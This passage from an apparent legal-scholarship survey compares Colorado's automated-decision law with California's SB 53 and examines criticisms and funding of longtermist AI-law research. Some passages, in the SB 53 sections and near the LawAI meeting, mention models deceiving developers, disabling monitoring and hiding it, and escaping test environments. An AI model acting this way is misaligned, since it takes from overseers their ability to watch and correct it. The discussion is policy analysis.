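The law defines human review more strictly than its predecessor's summary did. The reviewer must have training, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the computer's output. These requirements address the problem Citron noticed in hearing officers almost twenty years earlier. But the law drops the general duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the annual checks for discrimination.

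Only the attorney general can enforce these new duties. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee's time. Someone who suffers discrimination can still sue under older laws.

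The attorney general was still writing the detailed rules in late 2026. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a one-year delay once the final rules were published. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. The privacy organization EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

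### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies only to frontier developers and deals only with catastrophic risk, so it does not cover how an AI system treats a job applicant.

| | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings someone under the law | Use in an important decision about a person | Training with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of any size, with some exceptions | Frontier developers, with extra duties for the largest |
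| Main duties | Notices, explanations, corrections, human review | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports |
| Who receives the information | Deployers and the people affected | The public, and for some reports only the state |
| Who can enforce the new duties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who else can sue | Victims of discrimination, under older laws | Safety staff whose employer retaliates against them |

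AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains emergency rules that have no equivalent in Colorado. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

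The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone gets hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The escape of an OpenAI model in July 2026 might therefore fall outside the definition, even though it is the kind of warning that Weil's proposal depends on.

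### One company under both laws

The contrast is clearest when both laws apply to the same company. Suppose a large developer sells a hiring tool based on its frontier model, and an employer in Denver uses it to screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications. The tool passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women (the figures are invented).

Women pass at 20 per cent and men at 30 per cent, so the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. But each of the 800 rejected women learns only about her own case. If her data is accurate, there is nothing for her to correct. A human reviewer might reconsider her application without seeing the other 1,999 applications, and could reasonably reject it again.

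Barocas and Selbst's work explains why this matters. The discrimination is in a pattern that individual rights do little to reveal. The annual checks in Colorado's 2024 law would have made the employer look for it. Under the new law, a woman who suspects discrimination can sue under the older statutes and try to get the figures from the employer. The employer might then defend the tool as a good predictor of performance.

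SB 53 would not help someone wrongly rejected by an AI tool, even if the tool had wrongly rejected a million people. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, and models that evade control.

Now suppose the developer is using a newer model internally, and the model disables a monitoring system and hides what it has done. SB 53 could require a report within 15 days. Colorado's law would not apply, because the model has made no decision about a consumer. Its definition of a developer also excludes any company that builds and uses a system only for internal purposes and does not offer it to others for important decisions. This exclusion is sensible for a law about hiring and housing, but a lawyer worried about catastrophe would notice that it leaves out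 the period before release, when a dangerous model may already be in use inside the company.

That lawyer would also doubt the value of rights that apply only after a bad outcome. A rejected applicant can get another hearing, and a company can often correct a mistake within 60 days, but neither remedy would undo a biological attack. To prevent irreversible harm, someone has to examine the model before the harm occurs, and SB 53's main advantage over Colorado's law is that it provides for this.

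A due process scholar would be more critical of California's secrecy. Reports of incidents and of risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials have good reason to conceal how thieves could steal a model, but the people in danger cannot check whether officials responded well. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymized and combined.

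Mainstream scholars would also notice that the phrase "single incident" in SB 53 can exclude a large harm that happens to one person at a time. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in separate conversations, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the law, although they would be four times its threshold of 50 for one event. The families' lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI concern harm of this kind.

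The fines also reflect different ideas of harm. *A Deep Dive into Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, puts the maximum under Colorado's 2024 law at $20,000 per violation, through a consumer protection act that the new law also uses. If the Denver employer sent no explanation to any of the 1,500 people it rejected, and a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that concealed one critical incident would face a fine of at most $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage that makes a risk catastrophic. SB 53's fines do not apply to smaller frontier developers.

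Kaminski's criticism of risk regulation also applies to SB 53, which gives victims no compensation, so they would have to rely on tort law. The statute's strength is in what it makes companies write down, which could help victims prove negligence later. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that even this requirement may be hard to enforce, because the state would have to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

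### Where the agendas meet

In both laws, legislators settled on disclosure after abandoning stronger requirements. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, much as Colorado's first law required reasonable care against discrimination. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and describes its approach as "very light-touch". Before passing SB 53, the California Legislature weakened it further by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

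The sponsors of the Colorado replacement defended disclosure in terms that Citron would recognize. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* argued that people who lose a job or a home through automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". Disclosure appeals to legislators in both fields because it costs companies less than a duty to achieve a safe or fair result. But disclosure rules in both fields can be challenged under the First Amendment. xAI has used free-speech arguments against Colorado's discrimination law and California's law on training data. If courts accepted Salib's theory that AI outputs are not protected speech, both scholars of discrimination and those who fear catastrophe would benefit.

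Both fields are also interested in audits, but hiring software is easier to audit because auditors can compare rejection rates and apply a familiar rule of thumb. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, so an outsider can check whether the company kept its promises but needs a separate standard to judge whether those promises were good enough. People who test software for discrimination have years of experience getting data from unwilling companies, and auditors of frontier models could learn from them.

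SB 53 protects whistleblowers more than Colorado's law does. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer who found that the same company's hiring tool rejected too many women would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators could extend SB 53's procedures to that engineer without deciding whether critical safety incidents or biased hiring is the worse danger.

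Both groups have to divide liability between a developer and the people who use its product. In discrimination suits, Colorado law allocates fault between developer and deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed, documented or otherwise provided for. This is reasonable for a hiring tool, since the employer decides how to use it, but it would be a poor model for catastrophes, because no developer markets a chatbot for building biological weapons. Under negligence law, the question is instead whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse.

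Another part of Colorado's approach might transfer better to frontier models. The law voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. A similar rule could stop a powerful developer from using its contracts to make smaller customers pay for its carelessness.

Scholars in both groups fear concentrated power, but they often mean different things by it. Narechania and Sitaraman are concerned with companies that control a market. O'Keefe and colleagues are more worried about a government whose AI agents will carry out any order. The remedies can conflict, because an antimonopoly scholar wants more companies to have access to chips and models, while the "Chips for Peace" plan and strict licensing would deliberately restrict access. For example, a licensing law that only three companies could satisfy might make their models safer but also give those companies more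 power over everyone else.

### Scholars who work across the line

Some law professors have tried to connect the two agendas. Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) begins with biased lending software and abusive chatbots, which Kolt accepts that governments should deal with. Because companies do not bear the full cost of damage to society, Kolt argues, governments should also prepare for rare, very large harms, as they do in public health and finance. Kolt later led the *Legal Alignment* paper with O'Keefe and others.

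Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin make a related argument in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). American proposals usually regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or driving. The three argue that this is not enough for a technology with so many uses, and that governments should also regulate AI itself. They discuss both present harms such as bias and the danger of human extinction. All three were known for work in established fields, Tokson on privacy and police searches, Arbel on contracts and consumer law, and Lin on environmental law, where scholars have long argued about how to act on uncertain but severe risks.

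These articles show that a scholar can take both kinds of harm seriously in the same argument, and that university law reviews will publish the result. But a legislature with time for only one AI bill, or an attorney general who can spare only half of one employee's time, still has to decide which harm to address first. Critics of the existential-risk movement say it draws attention away from present injustices.

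### Has the gap narrowed since 2023?

The people and institutions in the two fields have moved closer together. Professors at ordinary law schools now publish on catastrophic AI risk, the American Law Institute has taken up AI liability, and LawAI has largely stopped using longtermist language. Organizations with roots in privacy law now follow frontier safety too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, explains that law to readers who would once have expected to hear mainly about personal data.

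The two sides now also share opponents. The leaked draft of President Trump's 2025 order criticized SB 53, and the Justice Department attacked Colorado's law a few months later. Anyone who wants states to regulate AI, for whatever reason, has a stake in the resulting court cases. However, sharing an opponent is weaker evidence of agreement than sharing a theory, and a federal compromise could easily divide the two sides by preserving one type of state law and overriding the other.

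The separation remains clear in legislation. California's rules on automated decisions are part of its privacy law, while SB 53 is a separate statute with different definitions. Neither SB 53 nor the Colorado law covers the main harm the other addresses. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the California rules apply only when a business lets technology make a significant decision without real human involvement. With some exceptions, the business must let people either opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. A developer could be subject to both sets of California rules and assign them to separate teams that don't need to coordinate.

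The two agendas have also had opposite results in state legislatures. Colorado replaced its discrimination law with a weaker one before the original took effect, while New York and Illinois followed California in regulating catastrophic risk. One outcome did not necessarily cause the other, since Colorado's law faced its own objections over cost, vagueness and race. Laws on frontier models are also easier to pass because they affect very few companies, unlike a law covering every employer and landlord that uses scoring software.

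New evidence may bring the two groups of scholars closer. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due after the start of 2027, and Colorado's attorney general must begin reporting on enforcement in January 2028. Researchers who study catastrophic risk would then have official figures on real incidents, as scholars of discrimination have had for decades. If California reports none, readers will have to judge whether developers had no serious incidents, failed to report them, or had some that fell outside the law's narrow definition.

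## Criticisms of the research and its funding, and the replies

Legal academics have argued more about the ideas behind this research than about the organizations that produce it. The closest they have come to a public debate is sixteen posts on "Longtermism and the Law", which Verfassungsblog published in August 2022. Several contributors raised serious difficulties, but none set out to refute longtermism. The posts grew out of a conference that the Legal Priorities Project organized with the University of Hamburg, and the project counts five of them among its own publications. Scholars of climate law and technology regulation have been harsher. Their criticism was not about these organizations, but much of it applies to them.

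### Attention to present injustice

In *Against future generations* (2022), Humphreys objects to how climate lawyers and diplomats invoke people who do not yet exist. He argues that such appeals blur who owes what to whom and let people neglect urgent duties to the living even as they accept duties to "an abstract unformed future". On this view, a government can sound responsible about the climate of 2100 while refusing to help families already driven from their homes by floods. A similar complaint about AI would be that a legislature can pass a law on frontier models and claim to have dealt with the technology without helping someone whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected.

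Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023) reply in *In Defence of Future Generations* that Humphreys views the subject too narrowly. They draw on Indigenous law and environmental practice to show that people around the world have thought about duties between generations in more varied ways. This argument helps climate lawyers more than AI lawyers, whose concern for future people came mostly from philosophers at Oxford. Humphreys answered it and another critic's the same year, in *Taking future generations seriously*.

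Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, makes a related criticism of international environmental law. She argues that the concept of future generations is "deeply exclusionary" because those who use it have only some humans in mind, and that it also excludes every other species. The AI lawyers can answer the point about species, since many of those Bliss interviewed also wanted to protect future animals and possible sentient AI, and one Verfassungsblog post argued that longtermist lawyers should take animal law seriously.

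They are more open to criticism about which humans they have in mind. Bliss suggests that the group's privileged backgrounds may have made its members less alert to suffering in the present. He cites surveys of effective altruists in which 87 per cent of respondents in 2019 and 76 per cent in 2020 described themselves as only white. A community is unlikely to change that much in a year, so part of the fall may come from how the survey was done. About 70 per cent of respondents were men in both years. The Legal Priorities Project drew its staff from several continents, but its members agreed that white men and the Global North were overrepresented in the wider movement.

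Critics outside law also complain about the funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That is less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy has helped its main donors give away, and Bliss notes that effective altruists still gave more to global health and poverty than to any other cause. But a critic could accept both facts and still object that, within AI policy, the money favors one set of harms.

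The best evidence on whether concern about catastrophic risks from AI crowds out concern about its immediate harms comes from political science. In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. They were more worried about immediate harms in every case. These results count against crowding out among the public, but they are weak evidence about legislators, who have a fixed number of days in session, or law professors, who can write only so many articles.

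Some lawyers answer that the two concerns lead to the same policies. In his Verfassungsblog post, Mark Eccleston-Turner argued that the world cannot prepare for the next pandemic without correcting the deep inequalities in its health system. An internal report of the Legal Priorities Project observed that people with resources can often avoid the worst of a disaster. This answer works well for pandemics but is less convincing for AI, because a developer could remove all bias from its hiring tool without making its next model any easier to control.

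The objection has consequences for treaties. Bliss's interviewees found that some diplomats from the Global South resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because the proposals seemed to divert attention from their own people's problems and partly out of distrust of the countries where the theory began. One project member ran an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students in Nairobi, some of whom initially found longtermism "almost ridiculous" given the poverty, hunger and corruption around them. By the end, the fellows ranked people in the far future as the group deserving most concern. This shows that the idea can persuade people far from Oxford, but the person who taught the course also ran the survey, and students tend to think a subject is important when they have just studied it at length.

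### Speaking for people who cannot answer

Lawyers for social causes have faced a version of the accountability problem for decades. In *Serving Two Masters* (1976), the law professor Derrick Bell argued that civil rights lawyers had pursued racially integrated schools when many Black parents cared more about the quality of their children's education. The lawyers did this even though the parents could object, whereas future people cannot complain to their lawyers or replace them.

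Bliss found that the Legal Priorities Project's members took this problem seriously. He offered them several names for their approach, including "astronomical value accountability", a reference to the enormous number of people who might one day live. They rejected that name because it suggested strong longtermism, which most of them doubted. Some denied that they represented future generations. They said a lawyer needs a relationship of trust with the people being represented, which seems impossible without any way to communicate.

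They had two ways of dealing with uncertainty about what future people would want. One was to protect basic needs such as survival, which almost anyone would want. The other was to avoid irreversible decisions, so that later generations could choose for themselves. Preventing extinction clearly does both. But a permanent ban on some form of AI would protect future people while restricting their choices, as would military agents that no later government could release from a treaty. In his Verfassungsblog post, Oren Perez identified the same tension between long-term commitments and each generation's freedom to make its own choices.

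One of Bliss's interviewees thought it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, because they are biased against unlikely dangers and distant people. Critics have most reason to fear this position, since it gives an advocate grounds to discount any objection from the living. Most participants disagreed. Some worried that answering only to future people would leave them free to serve their own interests, and they used living people as a check. If an event cost $5,000, they reminded themselves that the same money could have saved a child from a preventable illness.

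Two replies rely on the law. Pedersen and Sulyok's *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* (2024) points out that domestic and international law have recognized for decades that future generations deserve consideration and representation, so lawyers working on AI safety did not invent the idea. Martínez and Winter's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) uses their surveys to argue that experts and the public already want the law to protect the far future. If so, these lawyers have some support from both groups, though respondents never said that AI should take priority.

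Courts appoint guardians to speak for people who cannot instruct a lawyer, such as infants, and can demand explanations from a guardian or replace one who does the job badly. Nobody appointed the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) to speak for future generations. Bliss mentions a proposal by Tyler John and William MacAskill that would come closer to guardianship by giving panels of citizens an explicit mandate to represent future generations. The panels could reject the experts' advice.

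The problem would be more serious if these lawyers brought cases. A warehouse worker injured by an AI-controlled machine might want a quick settlement, while the lawyer wants a ruling that will bind every developer. The project's members expected such conflicts, and an internal report warned against overriding or misrepresenting plaintiffs' interests, as had happened in some civil rights cases. LawAI mostly avoids the conflict by advising legislators instead of suing. Legislators can ignore its memos, and voters can remove legislators, so living people have a check on this work, though future people do not.

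### Dissent inside a small movement

The project's members relied on each other, rather than on clients, for correction. Bliss saw them ask for rounds of counterarguments in meetings and regularly debate whether existential risk mattered at all. They surveyed themselves about honest feedback and wrote a report on how to become more critical of each other's work. Other organizations in the movement offered prizes for the best criticism of the movement's conclusions. Bliss wrote in his notes that the group questioned its assumptions far more than his academic colleagues questioned theirs.

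The same meetings began with a round of "achievements and gratitude", and members answered each other's remarks with applause and hearts on screen. Some thought this warmth made disagreement easier because nobody took it personally, but one member worried that the group could become "too nice" to disagree. A more serious complaint is that the movement does not welcome some challenges to its basic method and conclusions. Among the critics who think so, Bliss cites Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk but are not lawyers and who made the complaint in *Democratising Risk* (2021).

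Both accounts can be true. People who share a goal can argue fiercely about how to reach it, and even about whether it is the right goal, but those who decide it is the wrong one will usually leave. Applicants who already knew something about longtermism also had a much better chance of getting a place at the project's summer institute. Internal debate therefore works well for catching weak legal arguments but poorly for discovering that the whole programme is mistaken.

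Scholars of social movements would advise the group to work within a larger public campaign, because they have found that lawyers then achieve more and are more accountable to the people affected. Bliss's interviewees were wary. They valued doubt, calm reasoning and loose loyalties, whereas successful campaigns usually offer certainty, strong emotion, a shared identity and a clear enemy. They feared that a mass movement would make the subject partisan and shift attention to smaller, more familiar dangers.

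Bliss recommends recruiting more people who have experienced injustice, while keeping a core of advocates committed to the original method. He only partly acknowledges the risk that, if the core continues to set the priorities, newcomers would make the movement look more representative without changing what it does. In fairness, many other lawyers don't explain their choices either. A study Bliss cites found that only 14 per cent of American public interest law organizations used extensive formal processes to make decisions.

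### Probabilities that courts cannot use

Daniel Bertram, who wrote the climate change chapter of the Legal Priorities Project's research agenda, set the clearest limits on the symposium's ambitions of any contributor. In Verfassungsblog's *Extratemporal Jurisdiction* (2022), he argued that judges should normally refuse to decide cases about harm in the distant future. Courts already need authority over a dispute's place, parties and subject, and he thinks they should also need authority over its time. He would leave speculation about distant scenarios to elected politicians or specialized institutions.

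Bertram would allow an exception for cases involving a credible threat to future people's ability to govern themselves. He rejects the wider test of whether present governments have power over future people's rights, because almost any state action would meet it. For example, a government that fails to prepare for pandemics affects the rights of everyone who later falls ill, but he knows of no court that has intervened for that reason alone. Under his test, plaintiffs would have to show a plausible threat to democratic choice before the court considered the evidence in depth. He mentions some uses of advanced AI as possible examples of such a threat.

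A proposal in the same symposium shows why he wanted limits. In Verfassungsblog's *In Dubio Pro Futura* (2022), Christoph Bublitz and Winter suggested that when the law allows several acceptable answers, the judge should choose the one most favorable to the future of humanity. Suppose a statute is unclear about whether an agency may stop a company from training a powerful model. Stopping the company could prevent an accident, but it could also let a more reckless competitor take the lead. The rule sets a goal for the judge but doesn't specify which reading achieves it, and a judge has no better way than a legislator to find out.

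Courts have sometimes acted on distant harm. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. But the people who won that case were already alive, and the judges could rely on scientists' estimates of how much carbon the world could still emit. American courts are stricter. In 2020 a federal appeals court dismissed a climate case brought by 21 young people because it doubted that judges could order an effective remedy. Plaintiffs who fear an AI catastrophe would have no agreed limit on risk to cite, and most would not yet have suffered an injury.

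Richard Posner, a judge, put much of the blame on lawyers. In *Catastrophe* he complained that they learn to defend a client's position instead of testing whether it is true, and that few understand probability well enough to deal with rare disasters. He proposed better scientific training. The Legal Priorities Project's members had little scientific background but tried to adopt the habits he wanted. They praised people for changing their minds and distrusted anyone who sounded too certain.

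They did not always keep those habits in public. Several told Bliss that they played down uncertainty when talking to policymakers, and one said that the language of effective altruism would not go over well with them and that "you need to speak a different dialect". Most advocates simplify, but these advocates' case rests on rough guesses, so a legislator who hears the conclusion without the doubts cannot judge how much to rely on it.

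The charge of speculation is strongest against proposals that require a judge or jury to quantify the danger, as Weil's punitive damages would. It is much weaker against most of LawAI's work, which recommends legislation requiring reports, tests and safety plans. Legislators often act on uncertain risks, and they can change a law that proves unnecessary.

LawAI (2026) describes a meeting it held with a Washington think tank in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, including the July escape from OpenAI's test environment. Because of these incidents, a lawyer can now describe a specific failure to a congressional committee instead of quoting a philosopher's estimate. The incidents show that agents can escape, but the probability that an escape would kill millions of people, which matters most for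 assessing catastrophic risk, is still a guess.

### Rules that suit large developers

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators make the same mistake with every new technology. People respond to inventions, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, with wonder, then fear, then a need to legislate. In Dickinson's view, the resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace old legal principles with special rules that soon fail. The criticism is aimed at technology law in general, including rules on algorithmic decisions and advertising that are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

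Compute thresholds fit his description of special rules that soon fail, because better algorithms keep making them obsolete. Weil's proposal mostly doesn't fit it, because it starts from tort principles that courts already apply to explosives and wild animals. Negligence law, which Ramakrishnan defends, is even older.

The usual reply to the charge of protecting large companies is that the state laws place their main duties only on developers with revenue over $500 million. This threshold protects start-ups but not every challenger. If audits and safety staff cost each covered company $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.025 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. Compulsory insurance and licensing would probably widen the gap, because insurers and regulators will find it easier to trust a company with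 a long record.

The large companies' behavior is mixed evidence. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, so they probably did not expect it to shield them from competition. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53. A company can dislike strict rules and still benefit from moderate ones that its smaller rivals find harder to meet.

Some donors also have a financial stake in how AI is regulated. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Rules that helped Anthropic could therefore benefit two people who have funded legal research on AI safety. There is no sign that any lawyer changed an argument for this reason, and the strict liability Weil wants would be expensive for Anthropic. But a reader deciding how far to trust a paper on licensing would reasonably want to know about the investments.

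Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua had already addressed market power in two posts on competition law for the 2022 symposium. They argued that writers on antitrust and regulation had paid too little attention to computing power, even though its suppliers may have substantial market power. They also expected European competition law to remain a strong tool in many future scenarios. LawAI could best answer Dickinson by examining how each rule it recommends would affect competition.

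### Who decides what is important

A few donors supported most of the early work, and the Legal Priorities Project said in its 2022 report that it had relied "primarily" on large effective altruist grantmakers. Lawyers may therefore study whatever these donors consider important, and other scholars may mistake the resulting papers for a consensus.

Donors can have this effect without dictating conclusions. The project started its summer institute partly because an Open Philanthropy survey had found that in-person events were good at drawing people in. The invitation to the Hamburg conference, The Faculty Lounge's *Call for Proposals* (2021), encouraged applicants to consult the project's research agenda for promising topics. The organizers admitted 29 of the 67 researchers who applied. The project also paid small stipends to student reading groups in Mexico. Each step was open and ordinary,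 but together they gave donors' priorities a way to influence the work of scholars who had never applied to those donors for money.

The project's defenders can point out that every source of funding influences research, since universities favor topics that bring prestige and government agencies favor their own programmes. The project published its criteria and invited people to dispute them, which few law faculties do. It also had outsiders judge its writing competition. But the project chose the competition's subject, and anyone who thought cost-benefit analysis was the wrong way to consider catastrophe had little reason to enter.

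Wider academic interest is evidence that the questions can attract people who do not depend on these donors. Kolt and colleagues work at many universities, and most had careers in other subjects before writing about legal alignment. However, their affiliations do not show who paid for the research, and some of them work at nonprofits that focus on AI risk.

### The Olin Foundation and law and economics

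Donors have changed American legal thought before. The John M. Olin Foundation, endowed by a chemicals and munitions manufacturer, gave about $68 million to law and economics before it closed in 2005. It funded programmes at Harvard, Yale, Chicago and other leading law schools. Law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyze legal rules, for example by asking whether a liability rule gives people a reason to take worthwhile precautions.

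James Piereson, who directed the foundation for many years, later told the political scientist Steven Teles that it chose law and economics because a dean would happily accept money for that subject but would have refused it for conservative constitutional law. Law and economics looked neutral, and Piereson expected it to lead people towards free markets and limited government. LawAI's lawyers have made a similar move from longtermism to statutory analysis, though mainly because officials could use the analysis and had grown wary of longtermism after FTX collapsed.

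*Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, measured the effect of one programme that Olin helped fund, an intensive economics course for federal judges. The law professor Henry Manne ran the course from 1976 to 1999, and almost half of all federal judges attended. The paper analyzed every published opinion of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the trial courts.

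Judges who already liked markets might have been more eager to attend, so the study compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, and used other judges to account for changes in the law over time. The course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and usually had more applicants than places, so Manne admitted them in the order they applied. This makes it less likely that judges enrolled just as their views were changing anyway.

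After the course, judges used more economic language and reached more conservative results in economic cases. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often and enforced competition law less strictly. They also gave longer prison sentences, though most people would not have expected a course on markets to change sentencing.

The study shows that a short course can change powerful people's decisions for years, but not that the judges became worse at their jobs. Some of them may have learned something true about how companies behave. The study also measured the effect of teaching, not scholarship, and a donor who pays for a hundred articles may have no such effect if no judge reads them.

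LawAI's fellowships are therefore a closer parallel than its papers. The parallel is still imperfect, because Manne taught people who already had the power to decide cases, and most fellows are at the start of their careers. The two former LawAI scholars who joined the European AI Office in 2025 are the closest to Manne's judges. A researcher could study the effect of such training with a similar design. The Legal Priorities Project turned away most applicants to its 2022 summer institute, so the study could compare the later careers of those who just got in with those of applicants who just missed, though nobody appears to have done this.

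The money also went to different kinds of institution. Olin mostly funded professors at established law schools, who had tenure and could disagree with the foundation without losing their jobs. Some used economic methods to argue for more regulation. LawAI's staff depend on new grants, so an unhappy donor could harm them more. But an article from Harvard carries more authority with judges than a memo from a young institute, so Olin's money had more influence. Open Philanthropy's grant to UCLA's law school followed Olin's model more closely than its grants to the Legal Priorities Project did.

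### Technology companies and their professors

Technology companies have also funded legal scholarship, and they have a more direct interest in the result. In its 2017 report *Google Academics Inc.*, the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability counted 329 papers from 2005 to 2017 that addressed policy questions important to Google and had some connection to its funding. Their authors included professors at leading law schools. Google had funded the authors directly in 54 per cent of cases, and an institution or group they worked with in the rest. Two-thirds of the papers did not disclose the funding, and even among directly funded authors, about a quarter did not disclose it.

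The Campaign for Accountability had received money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court at the time. Because the report counted indirect funding, its figures also include scholars who may never have known that Google supported their university centre. The report is better evidence of poor disclosure than of influence, because it did not compare what the same scholars wrote with and without the funding.

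Volokh and Falk's 2012 white paper on search results shows how hard it is to tell whether funding influenced a conclusion. Google commissioned the paper, which disclosed the funding and reached a conclusion that suited Google. But Volokh had defended broad protection for speech long before then. A company can find a professor who already agrees with it and help that professor reach more readers, without changing anyone's mind. The same is probably true of longtermist donors. Many of the lawyers they fund came to existential risk through effective altruism and would have held the same views without a grant, though they might have worked on tax or contracts instead.

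Most longtermist donors expect no profit from the research they fund, which makes deliberate distortion less likely. The lack of a profit motive does not improve their judgment, though, and a donor who sincerely believes humanity's survival is at stake may push harder than a company that wants a favorable copyright rule.

### What readers can find out

American law reviews have no common rule on disclosing funding. The Association of American Law Schools tells professors to acknowledge sponsored or paid research and disclose the funders' interests, but it does not enforce this statement of good practice article by article. Student editors mostly rely on what the author puts in the opening footnote.

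Bliss's article shows how much disclosure is left to the author. In the footnote, Bliss names the Denver professorship that paid for the study and thanks the Legal Priorities Project for access, but does not mention his residency there. He is open in the article about his closeness to the group. The project's annual report lists the residency without saying whether it was paid. A reader would have to compare the two documents to see the whole relationship.

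Institutes that are American charities must publish tax returns showing their income, spending and top salaries. They report their largest donors to the tax authorities, but most can remove the names from the public copy. California also required charities to give the state the same list in confidence, until the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) because it could discourage people from joining or supporting a cause. The First Amendment thus protects the anonymity of donors to AI research, as well as developers who object to safety reports.

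Disclosure rules for people who address the government have gaps too. Witnesses before committees of the House of Representatives must disclose certain funding from federal agencies and foreign governments, but not grants from private foundations. Groups that file briefs in the Supreme Court must name outsiders who paid for the brief, but not donors who pay the group's general costs.

Donors often disclose more than the rules require. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both publish lists of their grants, and outsiders know about much of the Legal Priorities Project's early income from these lists. The project was more selective, offering a private version of its 2022 report, with confidential updates, to major donors and close collaborators. An organization may have good reasons to keep staffing or security matters private, but this arrangement gave donors a fuller account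 than it gave the scholars who were supposed to check the research.

Voluntary disclosure also fails when money comes through a donor-advised fund and the public cannot see who gave it, as with most of LawAI's 2024 income. An institute can name the donor if the donor agrees, but sometimes it does not know who the donor is, because these funds allow anonymous gifts.
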